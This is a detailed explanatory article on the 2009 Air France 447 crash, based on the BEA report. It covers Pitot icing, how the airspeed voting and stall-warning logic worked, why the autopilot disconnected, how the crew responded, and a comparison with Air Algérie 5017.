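# Air France 447 and automation that hands control back to an unprepared crew

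## The accident in outline and the terms needed to follow it

Air France flight 447 was a scheduled passenger flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic Ocean in the early hours of 1 June 2009. All 228 people on board died: 216 passengers, nine cabin crew and three pilots. The aircraft was a four-year-old Airbus A330, and both engines were running normally, but its airspeed measurements failed for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly by hand, and 4 minutes 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea. Most of what is known about those minutes comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA (Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses), the French state agency that investigates air accidents.

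### The flight

All times are in UTC, three hours ahead of Rio and two behind Paris. The aircraft took off at 22 h 29 on 31 May and by about 23 h 00 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 ft, at Mach 0.82 (82% of the speed of sound). The crew last spoke to air traffic control at 1 h 35. The aircraft was approaching the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of thunderstorms near the equator that flights between South America and Europe must cross.

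A little before 2 h 00 the Captain woke the second copilot. The Captain listened while one copilot briefed the other, and at about 2 h 02 he left the cockpit to rest. At about 2 h 08 the two copilots turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid echoes on the weather radar. They also slowed towards Mach 0.80 and switched on the engine de-icing.

At 2 h 10 min 05 the autopilot disconnected, followed seconds later by the autothrust, which sets engine thrust automatically. The likely cause was ice crystals in the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure total air pressure, which computers use to calculate airspeed. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls, and his inputs raised the nose. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 ft, and it stalled, meaning its wings lost lift.

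The other copilot called the Captain several times. The Captain came back at about 2 h 11 min 42, when the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 ft a minute. It hit the water at 2 h 14 min 28. The crew sent no distress message, and more than nine hours passed between their last radio exchange and the departure of the first search aircraft.

### The search, and the investigators' summary

French and Brazilian ships began to find floating debris on 6 June. Investigators already had 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had transmitted automatically between 2 h 10 and 2 h 15. Within days, they learned from these that the measured speeds had disagreed, according to the BEA's web page *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*. The messages did not record what the pilots had done.

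The investigators needed the two flight recorders, and finding them took almost two years. Each recorder carried an acoustic beacon, but towed listening devices detected no signal, even though they twice passed near the wreck. Sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed, the second of which covered 6,300 square kilometres of seabed. On 2 April 2011 a fourth campaign located the wreckage at a depth of 3,900 metres, about 6.5 nautical miles (12 km) from the last position the aircraft had transmitted. Salvage teams raised both recorders in early May 2011. Investigators recovered about 1,300 parameters from the data recorder and two hours of cockpit sound from the voice recorder.

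The BEA published its final report on 5 July 2012. It describes the accident as a succession of six events, given here in paraphrase:

1. The measured airspeeds were temporarily inconsistent, likely because ice crystals had obstructed the Pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law, a set of rules with fewer protections.
2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
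3. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed indications with the procedure written for it.
4. The pilot who was monitoring noticed the deviation late, and the pilot who was flying did not correct it enough.
5. The crew did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, did not react at once, and left the flight envelope (the range of speeds and altitudes in which the aircraft can fly).
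6. The crew did not diagnose the stall, and so did nothing that could have ended it.

Five of the six entries are about the crew, but the investigators looked beyond individual pilot error. Their human factors group, which included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science, asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded in the same way. If another crew probably would have, then replacing these pilots would not have made the flight much safer, and the explanation has to include the training, the procedures and the cockpit.

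A handover is the moment when automation stops acting and a person must act instead. The handover on this flight was justified, because the airspeed readings conflicted and the automation could no longer determine which were correct. The aircraft was not in immediate danger at that moment. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so without any pilot inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left while its pitch and altitude changed little. The list alone does not explain why handing a flyable aircraft to qualified pilots ended in the loss of everyone on board.

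### How a wing stalls, and why height does not help

A stall happens when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. It does not mean that the engines have stopped, and this aircraft's engines were close to full power for part of the fall.

For level flight the BEA gives the relation

m · g = K · Ps · Cl · M²

The left side of the equation is the aircraft's weight (mass times gravity). The right side is the lift that has to balance it, where K is a constant for the aircraft type, Ps is the pressure of the surrounding air, Cl is the lift coefficient and M is the Mach number. The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack. Cl increases with the angle up to a maximum, beyond which a larger angle gives less lift.

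Lift depends on the square of speed, so an aircraft that slows from 275 knots to 223, roughly as this one did in the first half-minute after the disconnection, needs a lift coefficient about 50% higher to support the same weight. It can get that only from a larger angle of attack. If the pilot keeps raising the nose, the wing passes its maximum lift coefficient, and pulling back harder then reduces lift. Recovery requires lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack, which loses altitude.

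The relation does not include height above the ground, so a wing stalls at 38,000 ft for the same reason as at 1,000 ft. The extra height only gives the crew more time to recover.

Angle of attack is also easy to confuse with pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. In the last recorded values, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 ft a minute, although its nose was 16 degrees up, as if it were climbing. Its ground speed was 107 knots, almost equal to its rate of descent. Ignoring wind, its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees, and the air was meeting the wing from far below.

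The range of safe speeds narrows as an aircraft climbs. Air pressure falls with altitude, so Cl · M² has to rise to compensate. At high Mach numbers the wing also reaches its maximum usable lift coefficient at a smaller angle of attack. The slowest safe speed therefore rises towards the fastest, which is limited by buffet, a shaking of the airframe caused by the compression of air close to the speed of sound.

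An A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack, or around 40 knots, from triggering the stall warning. That night Air France 447 climbed above its recommended maximum altitude, which was between 37,200 and 37,600 ft according to a simulation of its flight management system.

On this aircraft, the low-speed edge of the band was more dangerous than the high-speed edge. Test pilots never reached the upper buffet limit on the A330, and drag rises so steeply at high speed that flying past the speeds proven in testing is extremely unlikely. Yet pilots commonly regard overspeed as a serious risk, which the BEA attributes partly to basic theory courses that put the high-speed stall on the same level as the ordinary one. A pilot who has lost his speed indication at night may well worry about flying too fast when the greater danger is flying too slowly.

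### What the pilots had in front of them

Each pilot of an A330 has a primary flight display, which shows pitch and roll, airspeed, altitude and the rate of climb or descent. A smaller standby instrument repeats the essentials. The airspeeds on the primary flight displays come from three independent computers called air data references (ADRs), each with its own Pitot probe. Pilots use the term "unreliable airspeed" when the displayed speeds are wrong or disagree. None of the displays showed the angle of attack directly, although the stall warning depends on it.

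In cruise the autopilot steers and the autothrust controls engine thrust. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display, shows the pitch and roll to fly, so a pilot flying by hand can follow the same guidance as the autopilot. A central screen, the ECAM, lists failures and, for most of them, the actions to take.

Pilots of an A330 steer with a side-stick, a short lever beside the seat. The stick sends electrical signals to flight control computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces using rules called control laws. In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling value even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law replaces that protection with a stall warning, a synthetic voice followed by a cricket sound, so a pilot can stall the aircraft. In the version of alternate law that applied on this flight, sideways movements of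 the stick also acted directly on the roll controls, so the aircraft responded to them differently than in normal law.

### Three pilots for a two-pilot cockpit

Two pilots fly an A330. The pilot flying (PF) handles the controls, while the pilot not flying (PNF) monitors, reads out messages and talks to air traffic control. Air France limited flying duty to ten hours for a crew of two, but this flight had a planned duty of 12 hours 45 minutes. The airline therefore added a third pilot, which raised the limit to sixteen and a half hours and let the pilots take turns resting in a bunk behind the cockpit. All three had to be at their posts for departure and arrival. In between, each was entitled to at least an hour and a half of unbroken rest.

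Under the airline's manual, a copilot acted as relief pilot while the Captain rested. The relief pilot stayed in the right-hand seat, flew the aircraft, and made operational decisions according to the Captain's instructions. On flight 447 the Captain chose his relief only implicitly, before the other copilot was in the cockpit, and left no specific instructions for crossing the storm belt.

| Pilot | Age | Total flying hours | Hours on the A330/A340 | Role at 2 h 10 |
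|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 58 | 10,988 | 1,747 | Resting |
| Copilot, left seat | 37 | 6,547 | 4,479 | PNF |
| Copilot, right seat | 32 | 2,936 | 807 | PF and relief for the Captain |

The least experienced of the three was both flying and nominally in charge, with a much more experienced colleague monitoring him. The BEA found the timing of the Captain's rest understandable, since most of the airline's captains rested at that stage of the flight and the crossing looked normal to him. In hindsight the timing looks bad, and waiting until the storm belt was behind them would have delayed his rest by only about fifteen minutes.

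### What the record leaves out

The BEA investigates to prevent accidents and does not apportion blame. Blame was a matter for the criminal courts, which convicted Airbus and Air France in May 2026. The BEA's evidence is very good in some places and missing in others. The recorders do not store the weather picture on the pilots' screens, so what they saw there is unknown. Nobody knows how much they had slept in Rio, although the investigators heard no sign of drowsiness on the voice recording. Any account of what the pilots were thinking is inferred from their words and the movements of their controls.

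The most awkward gap in the recorded data concerns the airspeed on the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot flying. The data recorder stored the speed on the left-hand display and on the standby instrument. It stored the right-hand speed only when the left-hand speed was invalid, and it did not mark the switch. The BEA could partly reconstruct the speed supplied by the right-hand probe from fault data in other computers. That probe started to freeze within about a second of the disconnection and had cleared for good by 2 h 10 min 46 at the latest. Two different icing histories fit the evidence for the time in between, and the investigators could not say which was more likely.

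## How the aircraft detected conflicting airspeeds and disconnected the autopilot

An A330's computers calculate airspeed from two air pressures rather than sensing it directly. At about 2 h 10 min 04, two probes began to measure one of those pressures incorrectly, almost simultaneously. The autopilot disconnected within about a second.

### From air pressure to a speed

Air rams into the open end of a Pitot probe and comes to a stop, and the pressure inside, the total pressure (Pt), grows with the speed of the aircraft. Other sensors on the fuselage measure Ps, the static pressure of the surrounding air. For an aircraft flying below the speed of sound, the ratio of the two depends only on the Mach number M:

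Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 · M²)^3.5

The constants 0.2 and 3.5 both come from one physical property of air, the ratio of its two specific heats, which is 1.4. An ADR measures the two pressures and works the relation backwards to find M:

M = √( 5 · [ (Pt / Ps)^(2/7) − 1 ] )

The probes on the Captain's side supply ADR 1, those on the First Officer's side supply ADR 2, and a standby set supplies ADR 3. The standby instrument also takes its pressures from the standby probes, so it does not provide a fourth independent measurement.

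The BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 ft and Mach 0.8 whose probe ices up until the computed Mach number is 0.3. At Mach 0.8 the bracket in the first formula is 1.128 and the pressure ratio is about 1.52. At Mach 0.3 the bracket is 1.018 and the ratio is about 1.06. The surrounding air has not changed, so the whole difference comes from the probe, which measures about 30% less pressure than it should. This removes nearly nine tenths of the excess over static pressure, the only part that depends on speed.

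Pilots fly by calibrated airspeed in knots, which depends on the difference between total pressure (Pt) and static pressure (Ps). In a standard atmosphere at 35,000 ft, Ps is about 238 hectopascals, so in this example the difference shrinks from about 125 hectopascals to 15. The air data reference units (ADRs) convert the difference into knots with the same relation between pressure and Mach number, but use the standard sea-level pressure of 1,013 hectopascals in place of Ps. They then multiply the resulting Mach number by the speed of sound at sea level, about 661 knots. This gives 272 knots for the clear probe and 97 for the iced one, which are the BEA's figures.

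The error then spreads to quantities not obviously related to the Pitot probes. The static sensors on this version of the A330 read slightly high in cruise, and the ADR corrects their readings by an amount that depends on Mach number. A false Mach number therefore produces a false correction, and the displayed altitude drops by 300 to 350 ft on ADRs 1 and 2 and by about 80 ft on ADR 3. The sudden drop also briefly disturbs the displayed vertical speed. In the BEA's example, the computed outside temperature rises from −54 °C to −31 °C and the true airspeed (speed through the air, corrected for air density) falls from 461 to 182 knots.

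The aircraft's inertial units, which sense acceleration and rotation without using outside air, still give the correct ground speed of 431 knots. To reconcile that with a true airspeed of 182 knots, the computed wind has to change from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind. No real wind changes that much in a second or two, so anyone who saw the two numbers side by side could work out that the airspeed was false. However, the checks the BEA describes compare the ADRs with each other, not with the ground speed.

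### How ice blocks a heated probe

Ice got into the Pitot probes even though all three had electric heaters, which run continuously in flight, and small drain holes to let water out. Three separate computers control and monitor the heating, and the BEA found no malfunction in any of them.

Aircraft icing usually comes from supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point and freezes on whatever it hits. Hardly any exists below about −40 °C, and the air at the aircraft's altitude was a little colder than that. Ice crystals are already frozen, so they bounce off the nose of the probe and the rest of the aircraft without building up where a pilot could see them. Some enter the open tube, however, and get trapped there.

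The heater melts the crystals and the drains carry the water away, up to a certain rate. If crystals arrive faster than that, they form a barrier inside the tube. The pressure behind the barrier then drops towards the static pressure, and the calculated airspeed drops with it. Once the aircraft leaves the densest cloud, the heater melts the barrier and the reading is correct again. According to the BEA, the error usually lasts one or two minutes.

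The heaters worked and the pitot probes were not damaged. There were more ice crystals than the probes could handle, in conditions that can exceed those for which manufacturers have to qualify them. A mechanic who inspected the probes afterwards would therefore have found nothing wrong with them.

### Two separate monitors

Two sets of computers used the three airspeeds that night, and each set had its own way of checking them.

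Two guidance computers run the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight directors. By default, the first uses ADR 1 and the second uses ADR 2. If one of the three speeds differs too much from the other two, a guidance computer rejects it and continues with no loss of function, according to the BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2009). If the remaining two speeds then disagree, the computer rejects both. A guidance computer needs at least two valid ADRs and two valid inertial units for most of its functions.

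When one guidance computer drops out, the autopilot it was running disconnects. The autothrust switches automatically to the other computer, and the flight directors keep working because both pilots' displays show the orders from the computer that still works. The autothrust and flight directors are lost only when both computers have dropped out.

The flight control computers use a single "voted" airspeed, normally the median of the three measured speeds. If one differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject them as well and change from normal law to alternate law.

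The flight control computers also change to alternate law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots within one second, whether or not the ADRs agree. At cruising altitude, 30 knots of displayed speed is about 50 knots of true airspeed, and an aircraft would have to decelerate at more than twice the acceleration of gravity to lose that much in a second. Unless the aircraft has met a violent gust, such a drop must be a measurement error.

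The computers can detect that a reading of 97 knots differs from another of 275, or that the same reading was 275 a moment ago, but neither monitor tests whether a speed is true. A reading of 97 knots from an iced probe looks ordinary, because an ADR produces such values on every take-off run, and the main speed display treats a value as invalid only below 30 knots.

### Why a median fails when two probes fail together

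The following numbers are invented to illustrate the flight control computers' rules. The true speed is 275 knots throughout.

| Illustrative case | ADR 1 | ADR 2 | ADR 3 | Median | Result under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probes clear | 275 | 274 | 276 | 275 | Voted speed correct |
| One probe ices | 275 | 100 | 276 | 275 | ADR 2 rejected, average of the others 275.5 |
| Two probes ice within a second | 95 | 100 | 276 | 100 | Voted speed falls by 175 knots, change to alternate law |
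| Two probes ice gradually and together | 95 | 100 | 276 | 100 | ADR 3 rejected, average of the others 97.5 |

With one bad probe, the median is much better than an ordinary average, which would give 217 knots. However far off the bad value is, whether 100 knots or zero, the median would still come from a good probe.

When two probes are bad, the middle of the three airspeed values is also wrong. If both fail suddenly, the 30-knot check detects the drop and the computers stop relying on the speed. The last row shows a worse case, in which two probes ice over too slowly to trigger the 30-knot check and their readings stay close together. The computers then reject the correct ADR because it deviates from the other two, and continue with a speed that is wrong by 177 knots.

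Voting among three sensors relies on two of them not failing in the same way at the same time. Ice crystals can cause that kind of failure. The three probes are in the same cloud, so they tend to ice up together. The pressure in a blocked tube drifts towards static pressure, which corresponds to an airspeed of zero, so iced probes all err in the same direction. Two iced probes can therefore fairly easily give the same wrong speed, which would be unlikely for two computers with unrelated faults.

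Air France's briefing booklet for its A330 simulator sessions, which the BEA summarises, told pilots that the guidance computers would reject false speeds except in unusual circumstances. In those circumstances, according to the booklet, both sets of computers would calculate using the two incorrect ADRs, and the crew would have to act.

### The recorded order of events

On flight 447 the first two probes failed suddenly. Investigators rebuilt the sequence from the flight data recorder and from memory chips in the two guidance computers, all recovered from the seabed. The chips did not store exact times, so investigators matched their contents to data from the two flight recorders. The time at which the ADR 2 speed fell is given as a range because that speed is the one they had to partly reconstruct.

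| Time | Measured speeds | Effect on the automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 10 min 03.5 to 05 | ADR 2 speed falls | |
| 2 h 10 min 04 to 05 | ADR 1 speed falls, for less than one second | Autopilot disconnects (its alarm sounds at 04.6); normal law changes to alternate law |
| 2 h 10 min 05 | | Guidance computer 2 has rejected ADRs 1 and 2; both displays show flight director orders from computer 1 |
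| 2 h 10 min 07 to 10 | ADR 3 speed falls | Within the next second autothrust disconnects and the flight directors disappear |
| about 2 h 10 min 08 | ADR 1 speed falls again | |
| 2 h 10 min 14 | ADR 3 speed falls again | |

Autopilot 2 had been flying the aircraft since about 22 h 33. It depended on guidance computer 2 and disconnected when that computer rejected two of its three ADRs. Guidance computer 1 kept the autothrust and the flight directors going for roughly three more seconds, until the standby probe also iced up, so the crew had to take over steering first and then thrust.

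When the autopilot disconnected, ADR 3 was still supplying a correct airspeed. The guidance computer could not use it, because it requires two correct values and there was no second one to check the first against.

The flight control computers changed control law at the same moment. The BEA attributes the change to a monitoring function called "PITOT PROBE". The timing is consistent with the 30-knot check, but that link is inferred from the sequence of events. Because the airspeed from ADR 2 was already falling, even a brief drop in the airspeed from ADR 1 would have lowered the median.

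The lasting effects of that brief drop seem harsh. ADR 1 recovered in under a second before falling again, but the flight controls stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. When at least two ADRs agree again for about a second, the flight directors reappear automatically, but a pilot has to press a button to re-engage the autopilot or the autothrust. There is a reason to require a pilot for this, since the computers' only evidence that the speeds are good again is that they agree.

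### Detecting a conflict and knowing its cause

By 2 h 10 min 05 the computers had detected a fault in the airspeeds but had not identified ice as the cause. A leaking pressure line, a failed computer or a wiring fault would also make the ADRs disagree, and neither monitor distinguishes between these causes. The heating computers reported no fault because the heaters were working.

According to the list published in French by the BEA (2016), the first message that the aircraft transmitted to the ground arrived at 02:10:10 and read "AUTO FLT AP OFF". Over the next minute and a half, further messages reported faults in windshear detection, the flight control law, the autothrust, the collision avoidance system, the flight directors and the rudder travel limiter. All of these systems use airspeed directly or indirectly, so the automatic diagnosis had got only as far as naming effects of the airspeed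 problem.

The first message to name the Pitot probes reached the ground at 02:11:49, after the aircraft had stalled and 99 seconds after the first message of any kind. Part of that delay was deliberate, because the aircraft's maintenance computer waits a minute to group related faults before it sends a report. The message carried the code "1X2 / 2X3 / 1X3", which appears to cover every pair of the three probes. It placed the problem in the probes but did not identify which ones had failed or why.

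The BEA's second interim report traced ten of the 24 messages to the inconsistent speeds in the first minute and linked another eleven to airspeed problems between 2 h 10 and 2 h 14, so a single physical cause accounted for 21 of the 24. The specific message for the airspeed conflict, "NAV ADR DISAGREE", came only at 2 h 12.

At 5 h 17, three hours after the crash, an officer at Air France's maintenance centre took the diagnosis a step further. He looked at the messages and said that the problem seemed to lie in the Pitot probes. He added that he knew of similar cases in other aircraft that had flown through storms, information that the monitors did not have.

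The recorded air temperature may have offered a clue to the ice. The BEA studied thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s, and in twelve of them the recorded temperature rose by ten to twenty degrees during the event. Part of that rise came from using the false Mach number to calculate temperature. In some cases, however, the rise began before the airspeeds went wrong, which a false Mach number cannot explain but ice crystals collecting in the temperature probes might. A monitor that looked for such a rise could perhaps warn specifically of ice, although thirteen flights are little evidence on which to base its design.

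The investigators could identify ice only as the likely cause of the conflicting airspeed readings, because it had melted during the flight and left no physical trace. They inferred it from the pattern of the readings, the weather and earlier cases.

### Whether disconnecting was correct

The autopilot is disconnected because, as the BEA warns, one fed with falsely low speeds could command control-surface movements "that are incompatible with the aircraft's actual speed". The force on a control surface grows with the difference between total and static pressure. In the BEA's example, that difference is about eight times larger at the true speed than at the displayed one. If a computer sized its commands for 97 knots while the aircraft was flying at 272, the response would be far too strong.

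The autopilot disconnected by itself in all thirteen other cases, but in two of them the autothrust stayed engaged. On those two flights the engines' fan speed swung between 48% and 100% of its reference value, probably because the system added thrust when the airspeed reading collapsed and reduced it when the reading recovered.

Crews re-engaged an autopilot during the event in seven of the thirteen flights. In two of those seven, two airspeeds agreed but were both wrong, as in the last row of the illustrative table. The flight director crossbars reappear when two ADRs agree. This can encourage a crew to re-engage the autopilot, because the crossbars' return can naturally seem like a sign that the problem is over.

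These flights show that agreement between two ADRs is poor evidence of a true speed when ice is causing the false readings. An autopilot that kept flying whenever two speeds matched would sometimes be using false ones. The flights do not prove that continuing on false speeds leads to disaster. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes, including the two whose autopilots flew on matching but false speeds. The events were short, and a pilot who re-engages an autopilot can still disconnect it.

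A better objection to the disconnection is that the aircraft had lost its airspeed measurements and little else. The BEA noted in 2009 that none of the maintenance messages indicated a loss of displays or attitude information. Pitch and bank come from the inertial units, which ice does not affect. An autopilot that stopped using airspeed and held the existing pitch and thrust with the wings level would have had the measurements it needed.

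After rejecting all three ADRs, the flight control computers kept converting the pilots' stick movements into control-surface movements in alternate law. Designers could defend the autopilot's disconnection on the grounds that any autopilot needs to know roughly how fast the aircraft is going to judge how far to move a control surface, but the flight control computers had the same need. The automation could evidently work without a trusted airspeed, as the pilots had to do once the autopilot disconnected.

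The timing of the disconnection made it harder to deal with. The autopilot had been countering light turbulence for about 15 seconds, and just as it disconnected, a sideways gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying took over an aircraft that had begun to bank and whose controls had just changed how they responded to sideways movements of the stick.

It makes sense to treat disconnection as two decisions. Stopping every function that depended on the measured speed was correct, and the two flights with surging engines are good evidence for it. The case for giving up automatic steering at the same time is much weaker, because keeping the wings level did not require knowing which of the three speeds was true.

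### Air Algérie 5017, where the automation kept flying

On 24 July 2014, Air Algérie flight 5017 crashed in Mali on a night flight from Ouagadougou to Algiers, killing all 116 people on board. The Spanish airline Swiftair was operating the flight with an MD-83, an older twin-engined jet. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, the autothrottle (the MD-83's equivalent of autothrust) had been active since take-off and the autopilot since about 10,500 ft.

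Ice was again the likely cause of the false data, but the sensors were different. The MD-83 has pressure sensors on its engines' nose cones, which it uses to calculate the engine pressure ratio. The ratio is the pressure at the back of the engine divided by the pressure at the front, and it serves as a measure of thrust. If ice blocks the front sensor, the front pressure reads too low and the ratio comes out too high, so the engine appears to produce more thrust than it does.

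According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' account of the investigation, the autothrottle limited engine thrust because of the false readings, leaving too little to maintain cruising speed. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude, increasing the angle of attack. The speed fell from 290 knots to 200 in about 5 minutes and 35 seconds. The crew had probably not switched on the engine anti-ice system, which would have heated the sensors with hot air.

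That is a loss of about 16 knots a minute, or roughly a quarter of a knot per second, which is a hundred times too slow to trip a check like the A330's 30-knot rule. The autopilot also masked the problem for as long as it could hold altitude, because the only signs were a slowly falling speed and a slowly rising nose. Both systems worked correctly on the data they had, but together they flew the aircraft towards a stall.

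CEAIAC's *Final Report Accident near Gossi Mali to MD83 24 July 2014* (2016), by the Malian investigation commission, concluded that the crew were slow to recognise the falling speed and the rising pitch. They then failed to react to the buffet and to the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and they took no action to recover once the aircraft had stalled. The investigators could not explain the crew's actions exactly because the cockpit voice recorder was faulty and damaged, as Citizen Digital's *Mali jet crash report urges better training, systems* reported.

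Flight 5017 is an imperfect comparison with flight 447. Its MD-83 was an older design than the A330, the false data came from the engines, and the fall in airspeed was real. But it is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when the automation stays connected, and it counts against the idea that this would have kept flight 447 safe. The pilots of flight 5017 had more than five minutes to notice that they were losing speed, but no alarm alerted them to the change. Flight 447's crew had an alarm within about a second of the first bad reading, while the aircraft was still at its cruising speed and altitude.

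## Why the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled

The stall warning was the only alarm on flight 447 that identified the actual danger. It sounded for about a second soon after the autopilot disconnected, and later for 54 seconds without a break. It then stopped while the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and restarted ten times before the aircraft hit the sea. The warning system worked as designed throughout, but it relied on airspeeds that were wrong or had collapsed.

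### How the warning decides

In alternate law, a computer compares the measured angle of attack with a threshold. If the angle exceeds the threshold, the stall warning sounds and the general-purpose Master Warning light comes on.

According to the BEA, the stall warning threshold is constant below about Mach 0.3, falls in a nearly straight line up to about Mach 0.75, and then falls more steeply up to Mach 0.82. It has to fall because the warning should come before buffet, and the wing's limiting angle of attack falls as Mach number rises.

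There are three measurements of each quantity, and the computer takes the highest valid one. The warning sounds when

max(α₁, α₂, α₃) > T( max(M₁, M₂, M₃) )

where α is an angle of attack, M is a Mach number, T is the threshold, and only valid values count. Both choices favour sounding the alarm, because the highest angle is the closest to a stall and the highest Mach number gives the lowest threshold. They also give good protection against ice, because a single clear probe is enough to keep the threshold correct. All three have to ice up before it goes wrong.

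In cruise, each degree of the 1.5-degree margin corresponds to about 25 knots of speed, compared with 5 knots during take-off or approach. An aircraft that slows from 272 to 247 knots needs a lift coefficient about 21% higher to hold its height, so on these figures one extra degree adds lift equal to roughly a fifth of its weight. A gust or a pull on the stick that raises lift to about 1.3 times the weight would therefore use up the whole margin without any loss of speed. After the disconnection, the nose-up inputs on flight 447 raised lift to about 1.4 times the weight, excluding the effect of turbulence.

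| Time | Angle of attack | Measured speeds | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 10 min 10 to 19 | Briefly above the correct threshold | All three falsely low at times | Two bursts, 1.3 seconds in total |
| 2 h 10 min 51 to 2 h 11 min 45 | Rising from about 6° to more than 40° | At least one usable | Continuous for 54 seconds |
| After 2 h 11 min 45 | Never below 35° when valid | Repeatedly below 60 knots | Silent, with ten restarts |

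### Two bursts cut short by ice

The voice recorder picked up the warning from 2 h 10 min 10.4 s to 11.3 s, and again from 13.0 s to 13.4 s. According to the BEA's reconstruction, it should have continued until about 15.5 s and sounded again between 17 s and 19 s. The pilots therefore heard the warning for 1.3 seconds, when it should have sounded for at least five.

The warning probably stopped at those moments because all three probes were iced, so even the highest of the three Mach numbers was far too low. This raised the warning threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the aircraft's angle of attack. The correct threshold was probably nearer 4 degrees, since the aircraft had been cruising at about 2.5 degrees with a margin of about 1.5.

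The investigators say "probably" because the data recorder stored only one of the three Mach numbers. To find out when the warning should have sounded, they calculated the true Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and the result agreed well with the recorded one.

A threshold of 10 degrees is almost useless at cruising speed. Airbus later ran test flights in similar conditions, and its test pilots considered the buffet a deterrent at about 10 degrees, when the shaking at the pilot's seat reached an amplitude of 1 g. A warning set at that angle would have come with the severe shaking instead of before it.

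This early failure has probably had less attention than it deserves. The aircraft was not yet stalled, and a small movement of the stick would have kept it flying. But the crew heard only two fragments of an alarm that stopped by itself, as a false alarm would. The BEA lists these brief warnings among the possible reasons the crew did not act on the long one. Nobody can know whether five seconds of uninterrupted warning would have made a difference.

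### Fifty-four seconds of correct warning

By 2 h 10 min 51 the left-hand speed had recovered, so the computer had a correct Mach number again, and the stall warning sounded correctly at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees. Vibrations that may have been buffet began two seconds later and probably reached the deterrent level at about 2 h 10 min 57. The warning therefore sounded for about six seconds before the buffet became severe, and for another 48 seconds afterwards.

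Blaming the accident on the stall warning's logic doesn't explain why nobody lowered the nose enough to end the stall during the 54 seconds when the warning was working.

Another alarm competed with the stall warning for the crew's attention. The C-chord, which sounds when an aircraft leaves its selected altitude, filled 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of the long stall warning. Pilots can silence it with the Master Warning button, but that button was unlit. At 2 h 10 min 47, one of the pilots pressed the neighboring button, Master Caution, which was lit in amber. He may have been trying to stop the noise or just reacting to a lit button.

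### Not hearing an alarm, and not believing it

People can fail to notice a clearly audible sound when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. The BEA cites several kinds of research on why operators miss or ignore alarms.

The investigators cite Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and automation* (1997) on how operators may come to ignore warnings that are aggressive, rare or unreliable. A stall warning is rare for airline pilots, who are unlikely to meet an approaching stall more than a few times in a career. On this flight, the warning had also just behaved unreliably.

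Work by Wickens (1980) on the structure of attention supports the idea that processing an alarm takes mental effort, which the current task is already using when workload is heavy. The task or the response to the alarm then suffers, and sometimes both do.

Sight also tends to override hearing when the two conflict, and the investigators cite Colavita's *Human sensory dominance* (1974) and two later studies for this. Flying on instruments is mostly visual work, and the crew of flight 447 faced such a conflict. The display in front of the pilot flying has an arrow that projects the airspeed ten seconds ahead. When his airspeed reading jumped back up as the probe cleared, the arrow would have indicated acceleration at around the moment the stall warning began. The display had no symbol confirming the stall, because the marker for the stall warning speed disappears when the flight control computers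 reject the ADRs.

Most of this research is general, but a 2011 thesis by Scannella includes a study of brain activity during a piloting task. The BEA says it "seems to confirm" that, under a heavy workload, people favour what they see and disregard critical alarms when the two conflict. This shows that deafness to the warning was possible on flight 447, but it is weak evidence that it happened.

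There is also evidence for a different explanation, that pilots hear the alarm but do not believe it. The investigators compared reports and statements from crews in seventeen similar events. The crews had noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them, and many thought it was inconsistent with the situation. Interviews are a poor way to find alarms that nobody heard, so some crews may still fail to hear the warning. But on flight 447 the pilot flying selected full thrust shortly after the long warning began, which the BEA thinks was probably a response to it. Full thrust was part of the stall procedure at the time, along with reducing the angle of attack.

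The pilot flying seems more likely to have disbelieved or misunderstood the stall warning than to have missed it. The explanation is less clear for his colleague, who was busy calling the Captain.

The remedy depends on whether pilots do not hear an alarm or hear it and think it is false. In the first case, it makes sense to add a signal they can see or feel. In the second, another signal helps only if they find it more credible. The crew of Air Algérie 5017 did not react to the stick shaker or the buffet.

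### Silence below 60 knots

The stall warning stopped two or three seconds after the Captain returned to the cockpit, with the aircraft at about 35,000 ft and deeply stalled.

The probes were now clear of ice, but all the measured speeds became very low because the aircraft had lost much of its forward speed and the air was arriving from far below the nose. The forward-facing probes capture much less pressure from air that meets them at such an angle.

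On the A330, if the speeds from all three air data reference units are below 60 knots, all three angle-of-attack values become invalid. The computer then has no angle to compare with the threshold, so the stall warning does not sound.

The rule is sensible because an angle-of-attack sensor needs enough airflow to measure anything, and without it the warning could sound for no reason. Every aircraft is below 60 knots while it taxis and at the start of its take-off run, and a false warning then could be dangerous. Airbus had a related concern in July 2006, when it added a note to its stall procedure that a damaged sensor could set off the warning at take-off.

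The designers presumably did not expect measured speed to fall below 60 knots in flight, although the BEA does not say what they had considered. The rule used measured speed to infer whether the sensors had enough airflow, regardless of whether the aircraft was on a runway or at 35,000 ft.

### How lowering the nose could restart the alarm

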